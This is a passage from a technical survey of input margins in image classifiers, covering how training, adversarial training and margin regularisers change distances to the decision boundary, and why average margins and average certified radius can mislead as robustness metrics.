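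The stretching factor still differs between networks. To catch 95% of the vulnerable images, the threshold on the logit margin had to be 1.20 for one CIFAR-10 network and 11.04 for another. The logit margin can be used to rank inputs within a network, but not to tell which of two networks has the larger input margins. Setting a threshold requires measuring distances on a sample of images first. With that threshold, the team could estimate robust accuracy on the whole test set by attacking a few hundred images, and for most networks 300 were enough to bring the average error below 2 percentage points.

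Ngnawé and colleagues studied only robustly trained networks because they wanted to separate robust images from vulnerable ones. At 8/255, an attack can change the label of practically every image in an ordinary network, which leaves almost no robust images. The input margins of an ordinary network still differ, and its logit margins might rank them well, but the study did not test this. The correlation between the two margins might be weaker in ordinary networks, because Paiton and colleagues found that their boundaries are more curved than those of adversarially trained networks.

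A high logit margin does not certify robustness even in a margin-consistent network, because the ranking has exceptions and the study covered only ordinary test images. The adversarial examples from the distance measurements had very small logit margins and would have been flagged, but that is because FAB looks for points on the boundary, where the logit margin is close to zero by definition. An attacker who accepts a larger perturbation can go farther past the boundary, to a point where the wrong class's logit is well above the others.

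## How does training change the margin?

Ordinary training makes a classifier more accurate, but in most experiments it also reduces the average margin. The decision boundary moves towards the data while the error is still falling, and keeps moving closer after the error has levelled off. Adversarial training weakens or reverses this trend. Several other methods are designed to enlarge the margin directly, and the evidence that they work varies in quality.

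### Logistic regression on zeros and ones

The clearest case is a linear classifier, whose margins can be computed exactly. Wu and Yu trained logistic regression, a linear classifier with a smooth loss, to distinguish zeros from ones in MNIST, which a flat boundary can separate perfectly. The minimum margin rose towards the largest value any flat boundary can achieve, which is the value a support vector machine finds. The average margin, however, fell steeply in the first few passes through the data and then kept falling, on both training and test images.

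Both trends continued after the training error had reached zero. The test error never rose, so overfitting does not explain the fall. Wu and Yu also plotted the shortest perturbations that changed the label at different stages of training, and these gradually became too small to see.

They leave the theory of this trade-off to future work, but in the linear case a short calculation explains much of it. Suppose the boundary passes through the origin, the labels $y_i$ are $+1$ and $-1$, and the classifier labels all $n$ points correctly. The average margin is then

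$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{y_i\, w \cdot x_i}{\|w\|_2} = \frac{w \cdot \bar{z}}{\|w\|_2}, \qquad \bar{z} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i.$$

The average margin is largest when $w$ points along $\bar{z}$, which for classes of equal size is the direction from one class mean to the other. If the weights start at zero, every example has the same influence on the first step of gradient descent, so $w$ points exactly along $\bar{z}$ after this step. Apart from the effect of misclassified points, the average margin is therefore at its maximum after the first step, and any later turn of the boundary lowers it.

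Take a class A with nine points at $(5, 0)$ and one at $(0, 1)$, and a class B with their mirror images at $(-5, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$:

| Weight direction | Margin of the 18 common points | Margin of the 2 unusual points | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4.5, 0.1), after the first step | 5.00 | 0.02 | 4.50 |
| (1, 5), support vector machine | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Further training turns the boundary to give the two unusual points more room, which leaves less for the other 18. The example is extreme, and Wu and Yu note that the two margins need not conflict, for instance if the data are highly symmetric.

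*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and Srebro, 2018) proved that, under gradient descent, the direction of a linear classifier's weights converges to that of the support vector machine, which has the largest minimum margin. The theorem covers almost every data set that a flat boundary can separate into two classes, and losses that shrink exponentially as a point's score grows. It holds for any starting point if the step size is small and constant.

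Once the classifier labels every training point correctly, increasing the length of the weight vector $w$ lowers the loss further, so the weights grow without limit. A point at distance $\Delta$ from the boundary then has a loss of about $e^{-\|w\|\Delta}$. When the weight vector has length 10, a point at distance 1 contributes $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as much loss as one at distance 2. Because the loss falls exponentially with distance, the points nearest the boundary come to dominate the gradient, and the others no longer affect the direction in which the weights grow.

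### Distances in neural networks during training

Wu and Yu repeated the experiment on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 with logistic regression for all ten classes, a network with one hidden layer and a convolutional network. For the networks, they estimated distances much as CLEVER does, from about 51,000 gradients sampled around each image. The minimum margin rose and the average fell for every model except the convolutional network on MNIST, whose average stayed between 0.94 and 1.08.

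The rise in the minimum margin is weaker evidence for CIFAR-10 than for the zeros and ones, because the CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer misclassified 46% of the test images. Wu and Yu give misclassified points a negative margin, so when there are errors, the minimum comes from the misclassified point farthest from the boundary. If every distance halves, a minimum of −4 rises to −2 and a positive average falls, even though no point is farther from the boundary. The distance estimates are also doubtful because they share the weaknesses of CLEVER's sampling.

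The fall in the average has better support, because Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, also found it using a different estimator, DeepFool. They estimated the distance to the boundary for 1,000 training and 1,000 test images after every pass through the data. Their main example is a convolutional network trained for 40 passes on Fashion-MNIST. Before training, the images lay very close to the boundary. The average distance jumped to its peak after the first pass and then declined, quickly at first and then more slowly. Training and test images were about equally far from the boundary throughout. The decline was smaller for a fully connected network trained on MNIST.

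DeepFool's errors probably do not explain this decline. Mickisch and colleagues describe the network's outputs as probabilities, and linearising probabilities makes DeepFool's steps too long when the network is confident. Confidence normally grows during training, so this error should have lengthened the later distances. They recommend checking the results with other attacks. In their abstract they also claim the effect for CIFAR-10, but they leave those results to a later version of the paper.

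The average distance to the decision boundary declined much less with adversarial training. Mickisch and colleagues replaced half of every training batch with images perturbed by projected gradient descent (PGD), and the distance on Fashion-MNIST stayed high after the first pass through the training data. On MNIST it rose slightly and ended nearly twice as high in the Euclidean norm as after ordinary training. The training perturbations were bounded in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so the gain extended to the Euclidean norm as well.

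This comparison also tests whether the networks were too small to combine accuracy with large margins. On MNIST, the same architecture reached a near-optimal error rate with both kinds of training, so size was not the limiting factor there.

Misclassified images lay closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and moved closer still as training went on. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that training to reduce the loss moves the boundary towards misclassified images to correct them. An image that has just been corrected lies barely across the boundary, so it lowers the average distance for correctly classified images. Newly corrected images cannot fully explain the fall in that average, because the distances of correctly classified images in general also shrank. The gap between the two groups may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because networks tend to be more confident about images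 they classify correctly, and DeepFool overestimates distances more when confidence is higher.

### What theory says about networks

Theory does not promise a large input margin for a neural network, even after unlimited training. The main results concern homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters $\theta$ by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, analysed gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the loss is low enough, the direction of the parameters converges to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for solving

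$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, f(\theta; x_i) \geq 1 \text{ for all } i.$$

For a linear classifier, this is the problem a support vector machine solves, because the length of the weight vector equals how steeply the score changes with the input. In a deeper network, the length of the parameter vector does not determine that steepness, so finding small parameters that give high scores may or may not put the boundary far from the data. Meeting the first-order conditions also does not guarantee the best solution to this problem.

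*On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) summarises mixed results on whether gradient flow finds robust solutions. Frei et al. and Melamed et al. found settings in which it ends at solutions with needlessly small input margins. Min and Vidal (2025) proved that it finds robust solutions for certain shallow networks on clustered data, provided the networks use a modified ReLU.

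Smorodinsky and colleagues then ask how long ordinary gradient descent takes when the final solution is the right one. Their network has two ReLUs and a single number as input:

$$f(x) = \max(0,\, w_1 x + b_1) - \max(0,\, w_2 x + b_2).$$

It has to separate the points $-1$ and $+1$, so the best boundary is at 0, with a margin of 1. After each ReLU has become inactive on one of the two points, the boundary lies at

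$$x^* = \frac{b_2 - b_1}{w_1 - w_2}.$$

The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting values and is almost never zero. The denominator grows like the logarithm of the number of steps $t$, so the gap between the margin and its best value shrinks like $1/\ln t$. Making the gap ten times smaller requires raising the number of steps to roughly the tenth power. The same rate was already known for linear classifiers, but the paper presents this as the first such lower bound for a non-linear model.

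A common initialisation sets the biases to zero, which places the boundary exactly at the centre. Unequal weights then push it away, and it returns at the logarithmic rate. In simulations with 10,000 random starts, 2,368 runs reached a low loss. Of these, about a tenth have a numerator whose limit is at least 1, and in those runs bringing the boundary within 0.01 of the centre would take more than $10^{40}$ steps.

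The loss of margin in this example is smaller in practice than one might expect from that number. Under the paper's update rules, the denominator is roughly $\ln(\eta t)$ plus a small constant, where $\eta$ is the step size and $t$ is the number of steps. With $\eta = 0.05$ and a numerator of 1, the boundary is about 0.08 from the centre after a million steps, so the margin is already around 92% of its best value. Smorodinsky and colleagues think larger networks are highly unlikely to converge faster, but they prove nothing about such networks.

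*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas et al., 2020) describes an experiment in which a network ended up with a much smaller margin than the data allowed. The synthetic data have 100 coordinates, and either of two is enough to separate the classes. The first is $+\varepsilon$ for one class and $-\varepsilon$ for the other. Along the second, the classes alternate at intervals of 10, so a boundary midway between neighbouring points has a margin of 5. The other 98 coordinates are noise.

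When $\varepsilon$ was below 0.2, the trained networks separated the classes by the alternating pattern. Above 0.5, they suddenly switched to the first coordinate, which needs only a flat boundary but limits the margin to at most $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 1$, training produced a margin of at most 1, although a margin of 5 was possible. Test accuracy was 100% in both cases. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that training tends to produce boundaries that let straight paths connect points of the same class.

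### Small margins in the directions that separate the classes

The same researchers examined in which directions training brings the boundary close, using a version of DeepFool that searches only within a chosen subspace. They used a simpler data set, again with 100 coordinates, in which one direction separated the classes and the other 99 contained only noise. For a trained network, the median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the useful direction, 12.4 when the search could combine all 99 noise directions, and 102 when it could combine only three of them. DeepFool's usual errors are far too small to explain these differences.

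Nobody knows the useful directions for photographs in advance, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues sorted directions by frequency. They used the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns, from slow changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). Networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. Margins were more even across frequencies for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

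They then tested whether the images or the architecture caused this pattern by changing the data. When they swapped the low and high frequencies in all images and trained new networks, the small margins largely moved to the high frequencies for MNIST and ImageNet. They also trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed. It had very large margins in the high-frequency directions, and its accuracy on the original test images was only about 3 percentage points lower. Taking a network already trained on the original images and training it for a few more passes on the filtered ones had the same effect.

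A small perturbation of the training data can have a large effect on the margin. During adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the perturbations contained mostly low frequencies, yet the margins grew most at high frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that the perturbations hid some of the weaker features that separate the classes, and that training then stopped placing boundaries there. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy to 83%, compared with 93% for the ordinary network.

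Training on a few examples is enough to move the boundary near them. The team took a CIFAR-10 network with 90% accuracy, replaced 100 training images with DeepFool-perturbed versions that kept the original labels, and trained the network further. The boundary moved far away from those 100 images in the directions of the old perturbations, but changed much less around 1,000 other images. Accuracy stayed at 90%.

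### Training on the shortest perturbations

A first-order calculation shows why such training enlarges the margin. Let $g$ be the predicted class's lead over its competitor and $x + r$ the boundary point nearest to $x$, so that $g(x + r) = 0$. If a small update of the weights raises the lead at that point by $\delta$, the boundary there moves away from $x$ by about

$$\frac{\delta}{\|\nabla g(x + r)\|_2}.$$

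Training on the perturbed image with its original label raises that label's score relative to the others at that image. This increases the margin unless the update brings another part of the decision boundary closer to the original image.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this when they introduced DeepFool. They trained their four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more passes, using only perturbed images and half the original learning rate. The average normalised margin rose by 50% for the MNIST networks and by about 40% for NIN. Test errors fell slightly, whereas training on perturbations from the fast gradient sign method raised them:

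| Network | Original test error | After training on DeepFool perturbations | After training on fast gradient sign perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

The DeepFool paper suggests that training on fast gradient sign perturbations made networks less robust because the perturbations were too long. It tests this by multiplying DeepFool's own perturbations by 2 and 3 before training. The longer the perturbations, the less robust the network became. In one example, a magnified perturbation makes a handwritten 1 look like a 7, so training on it with the label 1 teaches the network the wrong label.

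The gains in margin are less certain than the gains in accuracy, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured margin only with DeepFool. DeepFool overestimates the margin, and the size of the overestimate varies so much between networks that the measured margin could rise by 50% without the decision boundary moving.

Standard adversarial training usually allows the same perturbation size for every image, which may be too large for an image close to another class and too small for one far from the boundary. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) therefore proposed *MMA (max-margin adversarial) Training*. For each correctly classified image, it searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the predicted label, up to a maximum length, and trains on the perturbed image. The perturbation size thus grows with the image's margin.

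Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues independently tested an MMA-trained CIFAR-10 network. Against perturbations of Euclidean size 0.5, its robust accuracy was 67.6% under AutoAttack and 63.4% when SuperDeepFool replaced one of AutoAttack's components. An ordinary network in the same comparison scored 0%, so the gain is real, although the standard AutoAttack overstated it by about 4 points. Accuracy on unperturbed images was 88.0%, compared with 94.7% for the ordinary network. The two networks may differ in more than their training method, so this gap is only a rough measure of how much accuracy MMA training loses on unperturbed images.

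### Adding the distance to the loss

Other methods include an estimate of the distance to the decision boundary in the training loss. Elsayed and colleagues penalise examples whose one-step distance estimate falls below a target. They reported better robustness than with the usual loss, but tested it with the fast gradient sign method and an iterated version, which are weak attacks by later standards. Training can also raise the estimate by shrinking the gradient at the training examples, even if the boundary doesn't move. Yan and colleagues consider the one-step approximation rough and possibly suboptimal in many practical cases.

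Deep Defense, a method by Yan and colleagues, uses the length of DeepFool's whole perturbation. The loss falls as the perturbation gets longer for a correctly classified image, or as the perturbation towards the true class gets shorter for a misclassified one, so that the boundary moves past the misclassified image. DeepFool's steps depend on the network's gradients, so training has to differentiate those gradients too. If training treated them as constants, they explain, it would only enlarge a rescaled logit margin.

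They report that training against DeepFool also helped against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which was not used in training. Wu and Yu tested Deep Defense with PGD on a CIFAR-10 network. At a perturbation size of 0.2, robust accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 37.4% after ordinary training and 61.8% after adversarial training. Accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 76.6% to 79.1%. Yan and colleagues later adapted the method with the main aim of improving accuracy, which had previously been a side effect.

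Wu and Yu's regulariser avoids any search for the boundary. It enlarges the margin in the second-to-last layer, where the classifier is linear, and tries to keep the earlier layers from stretching distances. With $\Phi(x)$ for the features in that layer, $w_k$ for the last layer's weights and $W_l$ for the weight matrix of layer $l$, the quantity to minimise is

$$\sum_i \text{loss}(x_i, y_i) \;-\; \lambda \sum_i \Big[\min_{k \neq y_i} (w_{y_i} - w_k) \cdot \Phi(x_i)\Big]_0^{\tau} \;+\; \beta \sum_l \|W_l W_l^\top - I\|_F^2.$$

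The brackets set negative values to 0 and cap large ones at $\tau$, so misclassified examples add nothing to the reward and a few examples far from the boundary cannot dominate it. The last term pushes each weight matrix towards being orthogonal, and an orthogonal matrix never lengthens a vector. If the layers do not stretch distances, a large margin in feature space guarantees a large margin in input space. Training takes about as long as usual.

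The results for networks with one hidden layer are the easiest to interpret. Under PGD, "smaller" means a perturbation size of 1.0 for MNIST and 0.2 for CIFAR-10, and "larger" means twice those sizes.

| Data set and training | Accuracy | Smaller PGD | Larger PGD | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.2% | 49.2% | 5.1% | 0.80 |
| MNIST, orthogonality term only | 96.0% | 80.6% | 34.1% | 1.36 |
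| MNIST, full regulariser | 96.0% | 81.0% | 38.4% | 1.41 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 54.0% | 26.7% | 10.0% | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, orthogonality term only | 50.1% | 41.7% | 32.6% | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10, full regulariser | 50.4% | 42.8% | 35.7% | 0.54 |

Robustness clearly improves against PGD attacks, which were not used in this training, but accuracy falls by 2 to 4 percentage points. The orthogonality term alone produces about 90% of the gain in average margin on MNIST and about 75% on CIFAR-10, while the term that directly rewards a large margin adds comparatively little.

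The scores for convolutional networks are less trustworthy. After ordinary training on MNIST, 87.5% of the images kept their correct label under PGD at size 2.0. If that were the true robust accuracy, the average margin would be at least 1.75. But Wu and Yu estimate it at 1.01, and in the experiments that introduced CLEVER, the Carlini–Wagner attack changed the label at an average distance of only 1.50 on a network of the same design. PGD probably got stuck and missed adversarial examples within its size limit.

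The score with the full regulariser was 97.3%, but part of that improvement may be due to gradient masking, because a larger logit margin can make the gradient of the loss too small for PGD to follow. Gradient masking may also have affected the Deep Defense scores, which barely fell between sizes 0.3 and 0.4.

### A network trained on SuperDeepFool's perturbations

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues checked their result with more attacks than the earlier studies. They trained a WRN-28-10 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images for 200 passes, then on SuperDeepFool's perturbations for another 60, with a maximum length of 2.6. For comparison they used a published network that Rony and colleagues had trained on DDN's perturbations. These are the median distances under five attacks:

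| Attack | Trained on SuperDeepFool | Trained on DDN |
|---|---|---|
| SuperDeepFool | 1.01 | 0.73 |
| DDN | 1.02 | 0.73 |
| FAB | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| ALMA | 1.06 | 0.71 |
| FMN | 1.43 | 1.43 |

Four of the five attacks measure a difference of roughly 40 to 50%. FMN measures none, but its perturbations are much longer than those of the other attacks, so they are weak evidence of where either boundary lies. SuperDeepFool found the shortest perturbations on the network trained against it, which suggests that the training did not just make that attack worse at finding short perturbations.

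The more robust network was also more accurate, at 90.8% compared with 89.0%. Its scores were much closer to linear near the data. Their average curvature relative to the gradient was 1.7, compared with 4.3 for the DDN-trained network and 74 for an ordinary one. This fits the flatter boundaries that Paiton and colleagues measured after adversarial training. However, the team did not retrain the comparison network, so other differences in training could account for part of the improvement.

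However, the network trained on SuperDeepFool's perturbations was only 0.6 percentage points more accurate than the DDN-trained network under AutoAttack with a Euclidean perturbation size of 0.5. It was 1.8 points more accurate on unperturbed images, so it lost slightly more images to perturbations of up to 0.5 than the DDN-trained network did. The gain in the median margin comes almost entirely from images farther than 0.5 from the boundary.

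## What does the average margin show, and what does it hide?

The average margin is the area under a curve that shows, for each perturbation size, the share of points that keep their label under every perturbation of that size. Curves with very different shapes can have the same area, so two networks with the same average margin can differ greatly in robustness at a given size.

### The average as an area

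Let $S(\epsilon)$ be the share of points in a data set whose input margin exceeds $\epsilon$. A point with margin $\Delta$ counts towards $S(\epsilon)$ for every $\epsilon$ from 0 up to $\Delta$. In a data set of $n$ points, it therefore adds a strip of height $1/n$ and width $\Delta$ to the area under the curve. Adding up the strips gives

$$\int_0^\infty S(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta(x_i).$$

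The curve $S$ includes points that keep a wrong label, but robust accuracy does not. For the average to equal the area under the robust accuracy curve, a misclassified point has to count as zero. The four points of the toy classifier in the first section, one of which is misclassified at a distance of 0.71, have four different averages:

| Treatment of the misclassified point | Average |
|---|---|
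| Leave it out | 2.83 |
| Count its distance as +0.71 | 2.30 |
| Count it as zero | 2.12 |
| Count its distance as −0.71 | 1.94 |

Only the average of 2.12 equals the area under the robust accuracy curve. Wu and Yu average the unsigned distance, so their result is larger than this area whenever the classifier makes mistakes. Multiplying the average over correctly classified points by the accuracy gives the area: $2.83 \times 0.75 = 2.12$.

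### Two models with the same average

Suppose two models classify every point correctly. In model A, every point is 0.6 from the boundary. In model B, half the points are 0.1 away and the other half are 1.1 away.

| | Average margin | Labels kept at size 0.5 | Labels kept at size 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 100% | 0% |
| Model B | 0.6 | 50% | 50% |

Model A is better for perturbation sizes between 0.1 and 0.6, and model B for sizes between 0.6 and 1.1. The two differences in area cancel. If the half of B's inputs with larger margins had margins of 1.3, B's average would rise to 0.7, but A would still be better between 0.1 and 0.6.

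The average margin $m$ sets an upper limit on $S(\epsilon)$, the share of points that keep their label under perturbations of size $\epsilon$. Points with margins above $\epsilon$ contribute at least $\epsilon S(\epsilon)$ to the average, so $S(\epsilon) \leq m/\epsilon$. With an average of 0.6, at most 60% of points can keep their label at size 1.0. The average gives no useful lower limit, because it is also 0.6 when one point in fifty has a margin of 30 and the others are almost on the boundary.

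### The case against average certified radius

Randomised smoothing derives a certified radius from the labels a classifier gives to noisy copies of an input, and researchers often compare smoothing methods by the average of these radii. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop doing this. They surveyed papers at major conferences from 2020 to 2024 and found ten that claimed the best results so far with a customised model. Seven of these based the claim on the average and did not show better certified accuracy at every radius.

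The average counts misclassified inputs as zero, so it equals the area under the certified accuracy curve, which plots the share of inputs with a correct label and a certified radius above each size. A useless classifier can still score well. If a classifier always predicts the same class, all noisy copies of an input get the same label, and only the number of copies limits the radius. Sun and colleagues compare this constant classifier with one that labels 90% of the noisy copies of every input correctly, using two equally common classes, noise with $\sigma = 1$ and a confidence level of 99.9%.

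| Noisy copies per input | Constant classifier | Classifier with 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking of the two classifiers changes twice as the number of copies grows. With 100,000 copies, which is a common choice, the constant classifier would reach 1.90, while the other could not exceed 1.28. The average input margin has the same weakness in a more extreme form. A constant classifier has no decision boundary, so the distance to one is infinite for every point, including the half it classifies correctly.

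Sun and colleagues also object that the average favours easy inputs. The radius rises steeply as $p$, the share of noisy copies that receive the predicted label, approaches 1. Raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to the radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76. Raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.4 on a hard input adds nothing, because the smoothed classifier still gets it wrong. This objection has less force for input margins, because a gain of 0.1 in distance counts the same for a correctly classified point near the boundary as for one far away. Someone worried about small perturbations would still value the gain near the boundary more.

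The researchers tested whether focusing on easy images is enough to raise the score. They started from ordinary training on noisy CIFAR-10 images and made three changes. Partway through training, they discarded images that the network often mislabelled under noise. They then showed it images with a large estimated radius more often and replaced random noise vectors with vectors of the same length that caused errors. The table gives the results for $\sigma = 0.5$, where they discarded a fifth of the training images. CAT-RS is the best earlier method in the comparison.

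| Training | Average certified radius | Certified accuracy at 0 | at 0.25 | at 0.5 | at 1.0 | at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise only | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Three changes | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The three changes raised the average by 35%, but the network misclassified more images even without an attack. Like models A and B, CAT-RS and the new method have almost equal averages and curves that cross, though the differences are smaller.

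The new method's claimed record is clear only at $\sigma = 1$, where it scored 0.843 against 0.815. At $\sigma = 0.25$, it averaged 0.561 over three runs, just below the 0.562 of CAT-RS. On ImageNet, its gain over training on random noise was 85 to 97% of the best earlier method's gain. Matching the earlier methods is still enough for the argument, because the new method neglects hard images by design.

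A higher average does not always mean lower accuracy. With only the first two changes, the average at $\sigma = 0.5$ was 0.672. Accuracy at radius 0 was 68.5%, almost the same as with random noise only, and certified accuracy was higher at all larger radii. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore came from the search for harmful noise vectors, and discarding hard images lowered accuracy little by itself. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the field has made real progress at large radii.

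They propose two replacements for the average. If everyone uses the same number of noisy copies and the same confidence level, papers should report the best certified accuracy at each of several radii, choosing the best $\sigma$ for each radius. If these settings vary, papers should report how $p$ is distributed over the test set, measured with many copies. Readers can then work out the certified accuracy for any setting without running the network again. For example, with $\sigma = 1$, 100 copies and 99% confidence, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires $p \geq 0.81$. The new method's expected certified accuracy is therefore 31.6%, the share of inputs that met this condition.

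Under this second proposal, one model counts as better than another only if, at every threshold on $p$ from 0.5 to 1, a larger share of its inputs lies above the threshold. Many pairs of models therefore cannot be ranked. At $\sigma = 0.5$, CAT-RS beats the earlier method SmoothMix by this standard, but neither CAT-RS nor the new method beats the other.

### The case for an average

Robust accuracy at a single size can mislead as much as the average margin. Model A would look perfect on a benchmark that tests only size 0.5 and worthless on one that tests only size 1.0. Computing the average margin doesn't require choosing a size.

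An average can also reflect differences at perturbation sizes that a benchmark doesn't test. In the previous section, the network trained on SuperDeepFool's perturbations had a median distance about 40% larger than its competitor's, but almost the same robust accuracy at size 0.5. Which result matters more depends on how large the perturbations are likely to be.

A capped average replaces every distance above $\tau$ with $\tau$ before averaging, which gives the area under the curve up to $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.5$, model A scores 0.5 and model B scores 0.3. Using a cap again requires choosing a perturbation size, but the result still depends on all the smaller sizes.

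The measured distances are enough to plot the whole curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size. Search methods give upper bounds on the distances, so a curve drawn from their results is an upper bound on robust accuracy at every perturbation size.

### Reporting choices that change the number

The same network can have very different average margins on the same images, depending on how researchers measure and report them.

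The choice of norm can change which network has the larger margin. For CIFAR-10, the Euclidean distance to a flat, randomly oriented boundary is about 44 times the $\ell_\infty$ distance, but this factor differs between networks. Suppose one linear classifier uses a single pixel, and its boundary is at distance 1 from an input in both norms. A second linear classifier gives two pixels equal weight, and its boundary is at Euclidean distance 1.2 from the same input but at $\ell_\infty$ distance 0.85. The second classifier has the larger Euclidean margin but the smaller $\ell_\infty$ margin.

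Distances are 255 times larger if pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1. Many networks also receive standardised images, with each colour channel divided by its standard deviation. Dividing by a standard deviation of 0.25 makes distances four times larger. If the channels have different standard deviations, a Euclidean distance between standardised images weights the colours unequally, and no single factor converts it back to the original pixel scale.

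Dividing each distance by the length of the image vector, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do, gives more weight to images with short vectors and can reverse the ranking of two networks. For example, suppose two images have lengths 5 and 20, and one network has distances of 1 and 1 while another has 0.5 and 2. The second network has the larger average distance, 1.25 against 1, but after division it has the smaller average, 0.1 against 0.125.

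The median margin is the perturbation size at which the classifier's label can be changed for half the points. A few very distant points barely affect it, but it can be unstable when the points fall into two groups. If 51% of model B's points had a margin of 0.1 and the rest had a margin of 1.1, the median would be 0.1 and the mean 0.59. If the two percentages were swapped, the median would jump to 1.1, while the mean would rise only to 0.61.

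Leaving misclassified points out of the average favours inaccurate networks. A network with 60% accuracy and an average distance of 1.0 over its correct predictions looks better than one with 95% accuracy and an average of 0.8. Counting each error as a distance of zero lowers the averages to 0.60 and 0.76, which reverses the order. Failed searches can matter even more. If a search fails on 10% of the images and finds an average distance of 0.5 on the rest, the reported average is 0.5 if the failures are dropped and 0.95 if each is assigned a distance of 5.

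### When the true class changes first

A large margin is undesirable if it extends past the point where the input belongs to another class. Let $\epsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the class a person would assign to $x$. If a network's margin at $x$ is greater than $\epsilon^*(x)$, the network keeps its label for at least one perturbed input that a person would assign to another class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call such inputs invariance-based adversarial examples. The previous section's example, in which a magnified perturbation made a handwritten 1 look like a 7, illustrates the same problem in training.

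Tramèr and colleagues tried to create such inputs by changing each pixel of MNIST digits by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched slightly shifted and rotated training digits of other classes for a similar one, then used it to alter the original. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. The team then showed 40 people a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. For 37% of the automatically altered digits and 88% of the hand-edited ones, at least 70% of the people who saw the digit agreed on a new label.

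They tested a network certified to keep the correct label on 87% of the test digits under any perturbation of this size. It gave the original label to 96% of the automatically altered digits, but its labels matched people's on only 63% of them. On the hand-edited digits, its labels matched people's 12% of the time. The certificate is mathematically correct, because the network does keep its label, but many of these perturbations should change the label.

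Networks that were more robust to ordinary adversarial examples did worse on images altered so that people would label them differently. Among digits altered by at most 0.3 that people then labeled differently, an ordinary network gave the new label to 33% and an adversarially trained one to none. There were only about twenty such digits, but networks trained against progressively larger perturbations showed the same trend.

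Test accuracy does not expose this fault, because the test set contains no such digits. MNIST images are centred and cleaned up, so a network can rely on features that would fail on less tidy images. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels, which predicts the digit 8 fairly well in MNIST and is not affected by perturbations of up to 0.4 per pixel. Training on rotated and shifted digits made robust networks' labels match people's more often, though networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than an ordinary network.

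For larger photographs, measured margins are usually far too small for a perturbation of that size to change what the image shows. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple using a perturbation of Euclidean length 19, whereas *SuperDeepFool* reports a median distance of 0.80 for an adversarially trained ImageNet network. Smaller objects can be altered with smaller changes, however, and some defences on CIFAR-10 aim to resist $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 32/255, which can be enough to turn one class into another.

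An average that took this into account would cap each distance at $\epsilon^*(x)$, but finding that limit requires human judgement for every input. A better distance measure would not remove the difficulty. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance that always agrees with people about which images share a class is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

### Do larger margins predict test accuracy?

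The theory of support vector machines links a large margin to high accuracy on new data. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, tested whether this link holds for neural networks. They used eight groups of trained networks, 550 in total, from a 2020 competition on predicting generalisation. All the networks fitted their training data almost perfectly but differed in test accuracy. For each network, the researchers averaged the input margin over up to 5,000 correctly classified training images to see whether networks with larger averages were more accurate on the test set.

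Within a group, the ordinary input margin predicted test accuracy poorly. Their rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) averaged 0.24 and was negative in two groups. These margins came from the one-step estimate, which predicted accuracy better than DeepFool's distances, so the estimates contain large errors. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) also concludes that input margins are "not a reliable or robust complexity measure", but it uses the same collection of networks, so it adds little independent evidence.

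Mouton and colleagues suspected that the nearest boundary often lies in a direction in which real images hardly vary. They therefore searched only along the first few principal components of the training images, which are the perpendicular directions that account for the most variation. If the rows of $P$ are these directions, the one-step estimate for a competing class $k$ becomes

$$\frac{f_{\hat{y}}(x) - f_k(x)}{\|P\,(\nabla f_{\hat{y}}(x) - \nabla f_k(x))\|_2}.$$

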